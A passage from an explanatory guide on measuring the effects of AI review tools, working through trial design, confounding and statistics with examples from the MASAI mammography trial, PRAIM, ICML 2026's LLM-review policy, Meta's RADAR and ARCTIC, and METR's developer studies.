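An organisation that plans to give everyone the tool can still measure its effect by staggering when teams get it. Suppose four teams start using it in months 2, 3, 4 and 5, in an order decided by a random draw. In months 2 to 4, the evaluator compares teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it. The draw prevents the organisation from choosing to start with the keenest team or the one in trouble.

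Work done with the tool has to be compared with work done without it in the same month. On average, work with the tool happens in month 4 and work without it in month 2. If misses were falling by 1 point a month anyway, pooling all the months would wrongly attribute a 2-point drop to the tool. Teams that already have the tool can also be a poor comparison for teams that are just starting, because the tool's effect on the earlier teams may still be growing.

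Four teams are too few to rule out luck. They can start in only 24 different orders, so even with a useless tool there is a 1 in 24 chance that the results fit the real order better than any other. Managers also have to keep to the randomly drawn order, because it is no longer random if overloaded teams can postpone their start.

### Random assignment and spillover

Random assignment during live work needs the fewest assumptions, because chance decides which items or reviewers get the tool. Assigning items usually gives the evaluator far more units than assigning reviewers. When reviewers are assigned, repeated reviews by the same person also provide less information than independent reviews would. But when items are assigned, the same person works both with and without the tool, and each way of working can affect the other.

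As in a user study, reviewers can learn from the tool and do better unaided work, which hides part of the tool's benefit. They can also come to depend on it and do worse without it, which exaggerates the benefit. Reviewers can also use the time they save on assisted items to read the unaided ones more carefully.

Having each reviewer work only with the tool or only without it prevents most of this, though colleagues may still talk to each other. A compromise is to assign each shift to one group. In the MASAI trial, the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read. This reduced switching within a session, but it couldn't stop habits from carrying over between sessions.

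### Silent running and unaided holdouts

Before launch, an organisation can run the tool silently, recording its output on live items without showing it to reviewers. De Vries and colleagues did this in the Scottish screening service for the initial readings. If an audit supplies gold labels, a silent run shows how accurate the tool is on local items, how often it fails to produce a result, and how many items each threshold would flag. It can't show how reviewers would react to the flags.

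After launch, the tool can still run silently on work that people review unaided, scoring each item without showing reviewers the score. The evaluator can then compare assisted and unaided review among items with similar scores. MASAI, a mammography trial, didn't score its control group's images at the time. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, describes running the same AI on those images afterwards, partly to test whether it reduced false alarms on low-risk images.

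An unaided holdout is a small, random share of items that reviewers continue to handle without the tool. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference that let some reviewers use large language models (LLMs) for limited purposes. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted this, the organisers picked 10% at random for review under a policy that banned LLMs.

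A holdout stays comparable as the items, the reviewers and the tool change, so an organisation can keep using it for years. But a small holdout gives a less precise estimate than an even split. For the same total number of items, the interval is about 1.7 times as wide with a 10% holdout and 2.3 times as wide with a 5% holdout. Withholding the tool from high-stakes items can also become hard to justify once there's good evidence that it prevents serious misses.

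### The MASAI trial

MASAI took place during ordinary breast screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, only mammograms with the top risk score got two readers. The radiologists could see the scores and, on riskier images, marks around suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the whole workflow and can't show what the scores or the marks would do separately.

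Removing a reader could have been dangerous, so the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* had a planned safety check after 80,000 women. The researchers could have stopped the trial at that point if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The usual rate was 5 per 1,000, and the AI group's was 6.1.

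The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final rates. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts of readings, recalls and cancers found at screening.

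| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

### Why "no worse" doesn't mean "fewer"

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it mainly tested whether the new workflow was worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, weighing the risk of extra interval cancers against the saving in work. The trial met this standard because the whole confidence interval was below 1.20. A secondary aim was to show that AI reduced interval cancers, but that would have required the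 whole confidence interval to be below 1.00.

The table compares MASAI's result with three invented ones:

| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Fewer interval cancers with the tool |
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | No worse, but not shown to be better |
| 0.85 to 1.35 | Inconclusive |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | More interval cancers, but still "no worse" |

As the last row shows, the size of the margin matters because a tool that is certainly causing some harm can still pass if the harm is smaller than the margin.

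Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. That's true of the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The data are consistent with anything from about 0.6 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI to 0.3 more. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

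The confidence interval is wide because it depends almost entirely on the 82 and 93 interval cancers. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.88 on the log scale reproduces the published interval. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction.

The result also passed only narrowly. By the same calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21. If both groups had had 88 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been 1.34 and the result inconclusive. The other results make a large increase in missed cancers seem unlikely, but the interval cancer result alone is not overwhelming evidence.

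### What the higher sensitivity means

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI (338 / 420) and 73.8% without it (262 / 355), a difference that is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer earlier could still save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary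 treatment.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. For example, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. They are encouraging, but they don't establish that AI prevented dangerous interval cancers.

### Readings are not minutes

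In the trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, but Lång and colleagues say they didn't measure the time saved. If each reading took 20% longer with AI, perhaps because the radiologist knew that nobody else would check it, the time saved would be 33%.

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimated how much staff time fewer readings would save in Norway. After they excluded readings longer than ten minutes, the median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds. They allowed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. Even so, reading screening mammograms took up only 9% of radiologists' time at the breast centres, so halving the number of readings would free 4.5% of their time.

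Extra recalls can use up some of the time saved on reading. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's work for each recall. MASAI's AI group had 48,444 fewer readings and 83 more recalls, although the rise in recalls could be chance. At the Norwegian average of 41 seconds per reading, the avoided readings would have taken about 550 hours, and the extra recalls would have used up about 15% of that saving.

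The saving also depends on the threshold for single reading. The scores from MASAI's safety check, which covered 39,996 women in the AI group, show how much:

| Rule | Readings, excluding consensus meetings | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 79,992 | – |
| Two radiologists read scores 8 to 10 | 49,528 | 38% |
| Two radiologists read score 10 only (MASAI) | 43,177 | 46% |
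| As in MASAI, but nobody reads scores 1 to 7 | 12,713 | 84% |

These totals assume that two radiologists read the 306 mammograms that the AI failed to score. The trial tested only the rule marked MASAI, and a different threshold could change both the workload and the number of missed cancers. Under the last rule, screening would have missed at least the six cancers that radiologists found among women with scores of 1 to 7. The Danish programme changed its threshold partway through the study, so its 33.5% reduction is an average over two rules.

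### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

PRAIM, a much larger study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, didn't use random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) explains that two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI tagged low-risk examinations as "normal" and warned radiologists who had cleared a highly suspicious one. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its radiologists had submitted a report through the AI viewer.

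The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful features. The AI group therefore ended up with more of the easy cases. Here is an invented example of the bias this creates, in a setting where the AI has no effect at all:

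| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Read without AI | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Suppose the tagged examinations contain no cancers, and radiologists find 15 per 1,000 among the others. The AI group then has 60 cancers in 12,000 examinations, or 5 per 1,000, and the control group has 90 in 8,000, or about 11 per 1,000. The AI appears to cut detection by more than half.

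Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. This method estimates each examination's chance of ending up in the AI group, called its propensity score, and then weights the examination by its chance of ending up in the other group. In the example, tagged examinations get a weight of 0.2 if read with AI and 0.8 if read without it, so they count as 1,600 examinations in each group. Untagged examinations get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so they count as 2,400 in each group. Both groups then have the same mix of tagged and untagged examinations, and both have a detection rate of 9 per 1,000.

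In PRAIM, the propensity score depended on which radiologists read the examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. After weighting, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar. The weighting was possible because the AI had also silently scored the examinations that radiologists read without it.

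The correction works only if the choice of viewer was otherwise unrelated to the chance of finding a cancer. A tag with two values is a crude measure of risk, and radiologists may have moved the most worrying untagged examinations to their usual software. That would make the AI look worse than it was. Adding the woman's age, breast density and screening history to the propensity score didn't change the result.

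The researchers also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have made no difference. They found a difference of 0.8% and concluded that no bias from reading habits remained. But the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias more than half the size of the estimated benefit.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found 22% higher detection with AI, compared with 13% higher in three randomised or paired trials. They point out that bias in the non-randomised studies would produce this difference. But the difference is weak evidence of bias, because the interval for the trials runs from 17% lower to 55% higher, and MASAI by itself found an increase of 29%. PRAIM and MASAI broadly agree on detection, which makes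 both more believable. PRAIM can't show whether AI saved time, because it measured reading times only in the AI group.

### Offering a tool and using it

People don't always use a tool they have, and sometimes they use one they aren't supposed to. In the ICML 2026 experiment, a restrictive policy banned LLMs, while a permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the restrictive policy said they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive one.

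An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering the tool by comparing groups according to the policy they were assigned, regardless of what people then did. Kim and colleagues found that 27.0% of the papers switched to the restrictive policy were accepted, compared with 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive one. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. The experiment didn't time the reviewers or check whether they missed flaws, so it can't show whether LLMs made reviewing faster or better.

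It's tempting to compare reviewers who used an LLM with those who didn't, but people who choose to use one may be busier or less expert. A safer method starts from the random assignment:

effect of using = effect of offering / (share using it when allowed − share using it when not allowed)

The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. On the same papers, those under the permissive policy wrote reviews averaging 199 characters longer. If the survey's 69-percentage-point gap in use applied to these reviewers, using an LLM added about 290 characters (199 / 0.69). This estimate assumes the policy affected reviews only by changing whether reviewers used an LLM. It applies only to reviewers whose LLM use depended on the policy, not those who would have used one either way.

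The estimated effect on review length depends heavily on how researchers measure LLM use. A program that detects AI-written text classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written when the assigned policy was restrictive and 35.4% when it was permissive. That gap of only 13 points would imply an effect of about 1,550 characters. The survey may overstate the gap, since reviewers may not admit to breaking a rule. A text detector, however, can't detect whether a reviewer used an LLM to understand a paper. The conference also hid instructions in the papers to catch banned use, but these flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the restrictive policy.

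The same uncertainty applies to the effect on scores. The policy changed scores by 0.002 points on average (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071), which rules out a large effect of offering LLMs. But if the true gap in use was 13 percentage points, using an LLM could still have moved a reviewer's score by half a point in either direction.

A manager deciding whether to introduce a tool mostly needs to know the effect of offering it, because some staff will ignore it in practice too. A developer who wants to know whether the tool works needs the effect of using it. The difference matters especially in a non-inferiority trial, because low use makes the two groups more alike, so a harmful tool that hardly anyone used could pass as "no worse". This was a minor problem in MASAI, where the AI scored more than 99% of the mammograms in its group.

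## Why might an efficiency gain not come from the tool?

A review team handles 1,000 items a week. Half are easy and take 2 minutes each, and half are hard and take 10. The team buys a tool and sends all the easy items to a queue where reviewers use it. Reviews in that queue average 2 minutes and reviews in the ordinary queue average 10, so the tool appears to cut review time by 80%. But every item takes as long as it did before, and the team still works 100 hours a week.

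The whole gap comes from case mix. Comparing easy items with easy items removes it, but this team has no unaided reviews of easy items after launch, so it has to use the ones from before. Those also took 2 minutes, and the gain is zero. The correction is easier when each queue gets some items of both kinds:

| | Tool queue | Ordinary queue |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 900, at 2 minutes each | 100, at 2 minutes each |
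| Hard items | 100, at 10 minutes each | 900, at 10 minutes each |
| Average time | 2.8 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Average if half the items were easy | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

The third row still makes the tool look 70% faster. The last row gives both queues the same mix, and the difference disappears.

Correcting for difficulty by grouping items only works if the groups are narrow enough. METR raises this problem about an estimate that the Claude chatbot increases productivity by about 17%. The estimate takes an 80% time saving from real chats and applies it to whole categories of work, such as translating documents. People probably bring the chatbot the translations it speeds up most, so the saving on the rest of the category could be much smaller. Items grouped as "easy" can also vary in how much the tool speeds them up, so random assignment is safer than any correction.

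### The changes that RADAR accepts

RADAR, Meta's system for approving low-risk code changes automatically, has this problem in a live deployment. Engineers revert the changes it reviews at one-third the rate of other changes, and those changes cause incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But Adams and colleagues also set out the rules that decide which changes can qualify:

| Source of the change | Main conditions |
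|---|---|
| A script that makes a fixed, predictable edit | People have approved the script. Individual changes need no risk score or AI review. |
| A script that uses a language model | Each change passes the risk score and an AI review. |
| An AI agent following stored instructions for one type of change | As above. The instructions have also caused no incidents and few reverts in the past 60 days. The change is among the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record. |
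| A human engineer | The author has a suitable role and belongs to an on-call team. The change passes the AI review and is normally among the safest 5%. |

RADAR also excludes open-source code and anything that needs additional reviews. Where an AI review applies, the model's confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10 that every edit is of a safe type, such as removing unused code.

These rules would create a large gap even if RADAR's own review had no effect. In the earlier example, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so flagged changes cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of unflagged ones (60/10 divided by 40/90). Most routes into RADAR accept a group much safer than the unflagged changes. The rules also select on the outcome itself, because stored instructions that cause an incident become ineligible.

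Meta needs to know how the same changes would have turned out with human review. It could find out by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers. For now, the best evidence is that experts examined RADAR's incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That's reassuring, but the experts made this judgement in hindsight, and no human had actually reviewed the changes.

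### A before-and-after result without the "before"

Meta later relaxed one of RADAR's thresholds, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the new threshold increased automation without making the code less safe, but they don't report the approval rate under the old threshold.

The safety figures don't isolate the effect of the new threshold either, because they cover all 535,000 changes that RADAR has reviewed. If 400,000 earlier changes caused 1 incident per 10,000 and 135,000 later ones caused 3 per 10,000, the combined rate would be about 1.5 per 10,000. That could still be far below the rate for other code, even though the risk had tripled. Reporting incidents separately for the changes that only the new threshold let in would be a better test.

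### What "over 330%" can mean

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer than RADAR's (4.3 times as long), which would make RADAR's time 77% lower, or that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long, which would make it 70% lower. It could also be an arithmetic mistake. The paper doesn't give the times themselves, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

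The paper describes this analysis as difference-in-differences, but the published result compares RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones and includes no times from before RADAR. Adams and colleagues think the reductions show that RADAR removed a real bottleneck "rather than merely accelerating already-fast diffs" (a diff is a code change). Without the earlier times, readers can't tell how fast these changes already were.

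The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower with RADAR, which makes the 330% harder to credit to faster review. If review is part of the time to close, faster review could account for less than a quarter of the hours saved in the 10-hour example. This estimate is rough because medians don't subtract exactly and some reviews happen after merging. Still, much of the gap may come from automatic merging, or from changes that were simple to finish.

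The paper's section on limitations is a lot more careful than its abstract. Adams and colleagues acknowledge there that:

- nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random, and the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout;
- updates to the AI models or the rules may have coincided with the new threshold;
- removing easy changes from the queue may have altered the waiting time for the others;
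- engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution, or fix a problem without recording an incident.

RADAR probably saves reviewers time, because people no longer have to read some of the changes it approves. The saving is the time they would have spent reviewing those changes. RADAR has merged about 331,000 of them, which would save 11,000 hours at 2 minutes each, or 55,000 hours at 10 minutes each. Using the average review time for all of Meta's code could exaggerate the saving several times over if these changes are quicker to review than average.

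### When engineers opt in

Meta took a more cautious approach to measuring another system, ARCTIC, described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026). ARCTIC summarises what an engineer wanted from an AI coding agent, scores how far the code strays from that (the "drift"), and points out the parts that most need attention. Engineers can then vouch for an eligible change themselves and may be able to merge it without waiting for a colleague.

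Because teams opted in, Maddila and colleagues report how many people used this process "rather than causal effect sizes". Engineers vouched for 37% of eligible changes, and 76% of those went through the faster route. These figures don't show what would have happened without the process.

The researchers are less cautious about the drift score. In a sample of 193 revised changes, drift fell by 5.76 points more, on a 100-point scale, when authors had seen the score. The researchers say the score "demonstrably influences author behavior", but authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed it, and those who did may have been more careful. The difference is also only borderline significant, because the published p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

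No one has attributed a defect to the self-reviewed changes, but 0.33% of them were reverted, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The paper doesn't report how many self-reviewed changes there were. A single revert among 300 would produce a 0.33% rate, so the higher rate may be noise. If there were only a few hundred changes, finding no defects would also be weak evidence of safety.

### A company that doubled its output

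In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

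The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The published percentages give a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes before the mandate, and to the 310 that had replaced them by the end:

| | Before the mandate | By early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
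| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, so nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but that can't be determined from the logs, so the count alone doesn't establish that reviewers became twice as productive. Over the same period, the share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

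The company's turnaround times show the same case-mix effect as the team with two queues. He and colleagues looked at the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025, then fell because a smaller share of changes received a human comment, and those changes took longer. Their share dropped from a peak of 48% to 21%. For changes with a human comment, the time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

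### What flat revert rates can and can't show

The share of changes that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, even though human review was thinner. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would probably have had to undo more of their work if reviewers had started letting through many obvious, disruptive bugs.

He and colleagues also checked whether engineers were fixing AI-written code instead of reverting it. Within a week of merging a change labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The 0.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, so these engineers seem to have been busier in general rather than busier fixing mistakes.

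Review can get worse even if the revert rate stays flat, because engineers may notice fewer defects when they read less of the code. If 2% of changes are defective and engineers notice half of those, they revert 1% of changes. If 3% are defective and engineers notice only a third, they still revert 1%, but the number of unnoticed defects per 100 changes doubles from one to two.

The total number of reverts matters as well as the rate. If the revert rate stays flat while the number of changes triples, there will be about three times as many reverts, and probably more bad code reaching users. A blind audit of randomly chosen changes from before and after the mandate would be a much better test of review quality.

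### When selection hides a gain

Selection can also make a useful tool look useless. METR's follow-up to its trial of experienced developers began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports two main estimates:

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

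METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit. Developers chose which tasks to enter before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

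Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers leave out of the trial. Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 4% of the time on two-thirds of them and 50% on the rest. The overall saving is about 19%. If the developer enters only the first kind of task, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 4%.

Problems can also arise after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest unaided tasks, the average unaided time falls and the tool looks worse. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had AI, so the recorded times weren't always for work of equal quality.

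The developers held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so the true benefit was probably larger than the measured one, as METR suggests. We can't tell how much larger, because developers can misjudge what AI will speed up. In METR's first trial, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

A review team can check for this by recording every item before anyone knows whether its review will be assisted, then counting how many assisted and unaided items reviewers finish. If they finish 500 of 500 assisted items but only 430 of 500 unaided ones, the average times for the two groups aren't comparable. Giving everyone the same work, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, prevents people from choosing what to work on, though they can still decline to take part.

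In a live rollout, the busiest reviewers may adopt a tool first, and their heavy workloads can then hide its benefit. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* suggest this is partly why developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. One developer built a review agent because reviewing could otherwise have filled eight hours a day. Comparing adopters' and non-adopters' workloads from before anyone had the tool would show whether the busiest reviewers adopted it.

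### Other changes at the same time

When an organisation introduces a tool, it often rewrites a policy, hires staff or reorganises teams in the same month. The company with the output mandate also went through several changes. Its output target applied to everyone from the same date, and new AI models came out during the following months.

He and colleagues tried to separate these with a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing developers who started using AI at different times. In their main estimate, AI use was associated with 1.46 times the output by April 2026, compared with the company's overall increase of 2.09 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from AI, the target or something else. Even the estimated average effect of starting to use AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

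One useful test is to repeat the analysis with a fake launch date. He et al. did this with August 2025, when no major model came out. A simple comparison of the months before and after gave an effect as large as those of the real releases, which showed that the comparison was picking up the general growth in output.

Staff changes can lower average review time, for example when two slow reviewers leave. Comparing only people who worked in both periods removes that effect. At the company He and colleagues studied, 246 developers were active both before the mandate and in April 2026. Their output rose 2.15 times, so new staff don't explain the increase.

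It also helps to look at work the tool can't affect. If a moderation tool reads only English, but review times fall just as much for Spanish posts, the cause is probably a new policy or better staffing.

### Launching after a bad month

Managers often buy a tool after an unusually bad month, when results would probably have improved anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a team's long-run average is stable, the expected result for the next month is:

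expected result = usual result + r × (bad month − usual result)

If a team usually misses 20% of violations but missed 32% last month, and the correlation r between one month's results and the next is 0.4, the expected miss rate for next month is 24.8%. A tool with no effect, introduced at the start of next month, would therefore appear to cut misses by about 7 percentage points.

Road safety researchers face this problem whenever a city improves the roads with the most deaths. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017) uses a fictional city where the average road has 0.1 deaths in a given period. If the city picks ten roads that each had one death, it should expect about one death among all ten in the next period even if it changes nothing. The city could use the average for all roads as its baseline, but that would be wrong for roads that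 really are more dangerous, just as a company-wide average would be wrong for a team that always gets the hardest items. The simplest test for a review team is to use its own average over the previous year or two as the baseline instead of the bad month.

Adding a comparison team can make the problem worse if the evaluator chooses it badly. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) explains how matching on earlier results can create a false effect. If team A always misses about 30% of violations, an evaluator might match it with team B, which also missed 30% last month but usually misses 20%. Team B then returns to 20% while team A stays at 30%, so team A's new tool seems to have made its miss rate 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Matching on long-run averages avoids most of this error.

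Some of the drop in drift scores reported in the ARCTIC study may not come from the tool. Maddila and colleagues kept only changes whose first version had a drift score above 25, then found that drift fell by 11.82 points on average in the next version. The score is typically off by about 10 points, so some of those first versions probably scored high by mistake, and part of the drop would have happened even if nobody had edited the code. Scoring the first versions a second time would show how large that part is.

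### Changed definitions

A new tool can change what a measure counts. Suppose a code change waits five hours for a colleague's first comment and takes another three hours to finish. The company then adds a bot that comments within ten seconds. If the software counts any comment as a review, the "time to first review" falls from five hours to ten seconds, but the author still waits eight hours. A study by He and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring time only from the first response by a person other than the author. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review records in their data.

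The choice of denominator can also change the result. The company's output grew 2.09 times when measured as changes submitted per active developer, but 2.31 times when measured as changes merged per engineer, including those who submitted nothing that month. Both figures are correct, but someone who used the first measure before launch and the second afterwards would get a ratio that doesn't show the growth in either measure.

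Researchers have many measures to switch between. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found 187 measures related to productivity, though a typical study used only five. The positive effects were also stronger in people's perceptions than in objective results.

To test whether a changed definition explains the gain, the team can recalculate the figures for both periods from the original timestamps using one written definition. If the old records lack enough detail, the team can run both definitions side by side for a few weeks and compare the results. It should also check the total time from start to finish, which is harder to reduce by relabelling the stages.

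### Reviewers who work to a time target

If a manager expects 15 reviews an hour, reviewers will tend to take about four minutes each, with or without a tool. When the tool makes an item quicker to check, reviewers may use the spare time to read more carefully or take a break. The logs then show no time saving, although the tool has made the work easier. If the manager raises the target to 20 an hour when the tool arrives, the average falls to three minutes because of the new target, but the gain is attributed to the tool.

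This invented example shows what would happen if the target alone determined the time:

| | Target of 4 minutes | Target of 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 4 minutes, 20% of violations missed | 3 minutes, 30% missed |
| With the tool | 4 minutes, 15% missed | 3 minutes, 22% missed |

A team that moved from the top left to the bottom right would report 25% faster review, all of it due to the tighter target. The tool here reduces missed violations but doesn't speed up review. Misses still rise from 20% to 22% because the tighter target adds more misses than the tool prevents.

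This kind of pressure seems common. In the *Level Up!* survey, 42% of developers said they felt pressure to review faster more often than they had before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said they felt it less often. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

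The best test is to assign the target and the tool to shifts randomly and independently, which fills in all four cells of the table. A team that can't do that can check the distribution of its review times. If they bunch just below four minutes for both easy and hard items, reviewers are probably pacing themselves to the target.

Output targets need similar checks, because people can meet them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces or by working longer. He et al. found little sign of either. The median code change grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output also barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose mainly as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. The added code may still be wordier or less useful than before, and these checks can't measure that.

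## Is a tool worth using if it saves time but misses more?

A tool that lets more violations through can still be worth using if it saves enough time and each miss does little harm. To decide, an organisation has to weigh minutes against misses. The simplest start is to put the change in each on its own axis, which gives four regions:

| | Fewer misses | More misses |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | Use the tool | Depends on what a miss costs |
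| More time | Depends on what a miss costs | Don't use it |

Lijo sorts published studies of AI assistance this way, and most don't require weighing speed against quality. Consultants and writers using AI for suitable tasks worked faster and better. Developers using AI in METR's first trial were slower and spent longer fixing problems after review, though the extra fixing time could be due to chance. In one trial, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but reasoned better, so whether it was worth using depends on how much the better reasoning is worth.

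For this comparison, the change in time is the difference between the ordinary average review times with and without the tool. The change in misses has to be the number of extra misses per item reviewed, because the missed-violation rate doesn't account for how common violations are. If a tool raises that rate from 30% to 40%, it adds 10 misses to a queue of 10,000 items when 1% of them are violations, and 100 when 10% are.

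### The break-even cost of a miss

Lijo's way of settling the "depends" cases is to work out the price at which the decision flips:

break-even cost = minutes saved per item / extra misses per item

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per item but misses three more violations per hundred items. It saves 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes for each extra miss, so it is worth using only if dealing with a miss later takes less than 600 minutes of somebody's time. The rule is reversed for a tool that is slower but misses less. A tool that adds 2 minutes per item and prevents one miss per hundred items is worth using only if a miss takes more than 200 minutes to deal with.

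The same tool can be worth using in one queue and not in another. If the tool that raised the missed-violation rate to 40% saves a minute per item, it breaks even when preventing one additional miss is worth 1,000 minutes of reviewer time at 1% prevalence, or 100 minutes at 10%. False alarms reduce the time saved because people spend time on appeals and second looks.

An evaluator can report the break-even cost without knowing what a miss really costs, and readers can compare it with their own estimate.

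### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that found a clear trade-off. In it, 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used a spreadsheet and interview notes to judge which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Details in the notes changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed. The consultants were randomly assigned to work without GPT-4, with it, or with both GPT-4 and advice on writing prompts.

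| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
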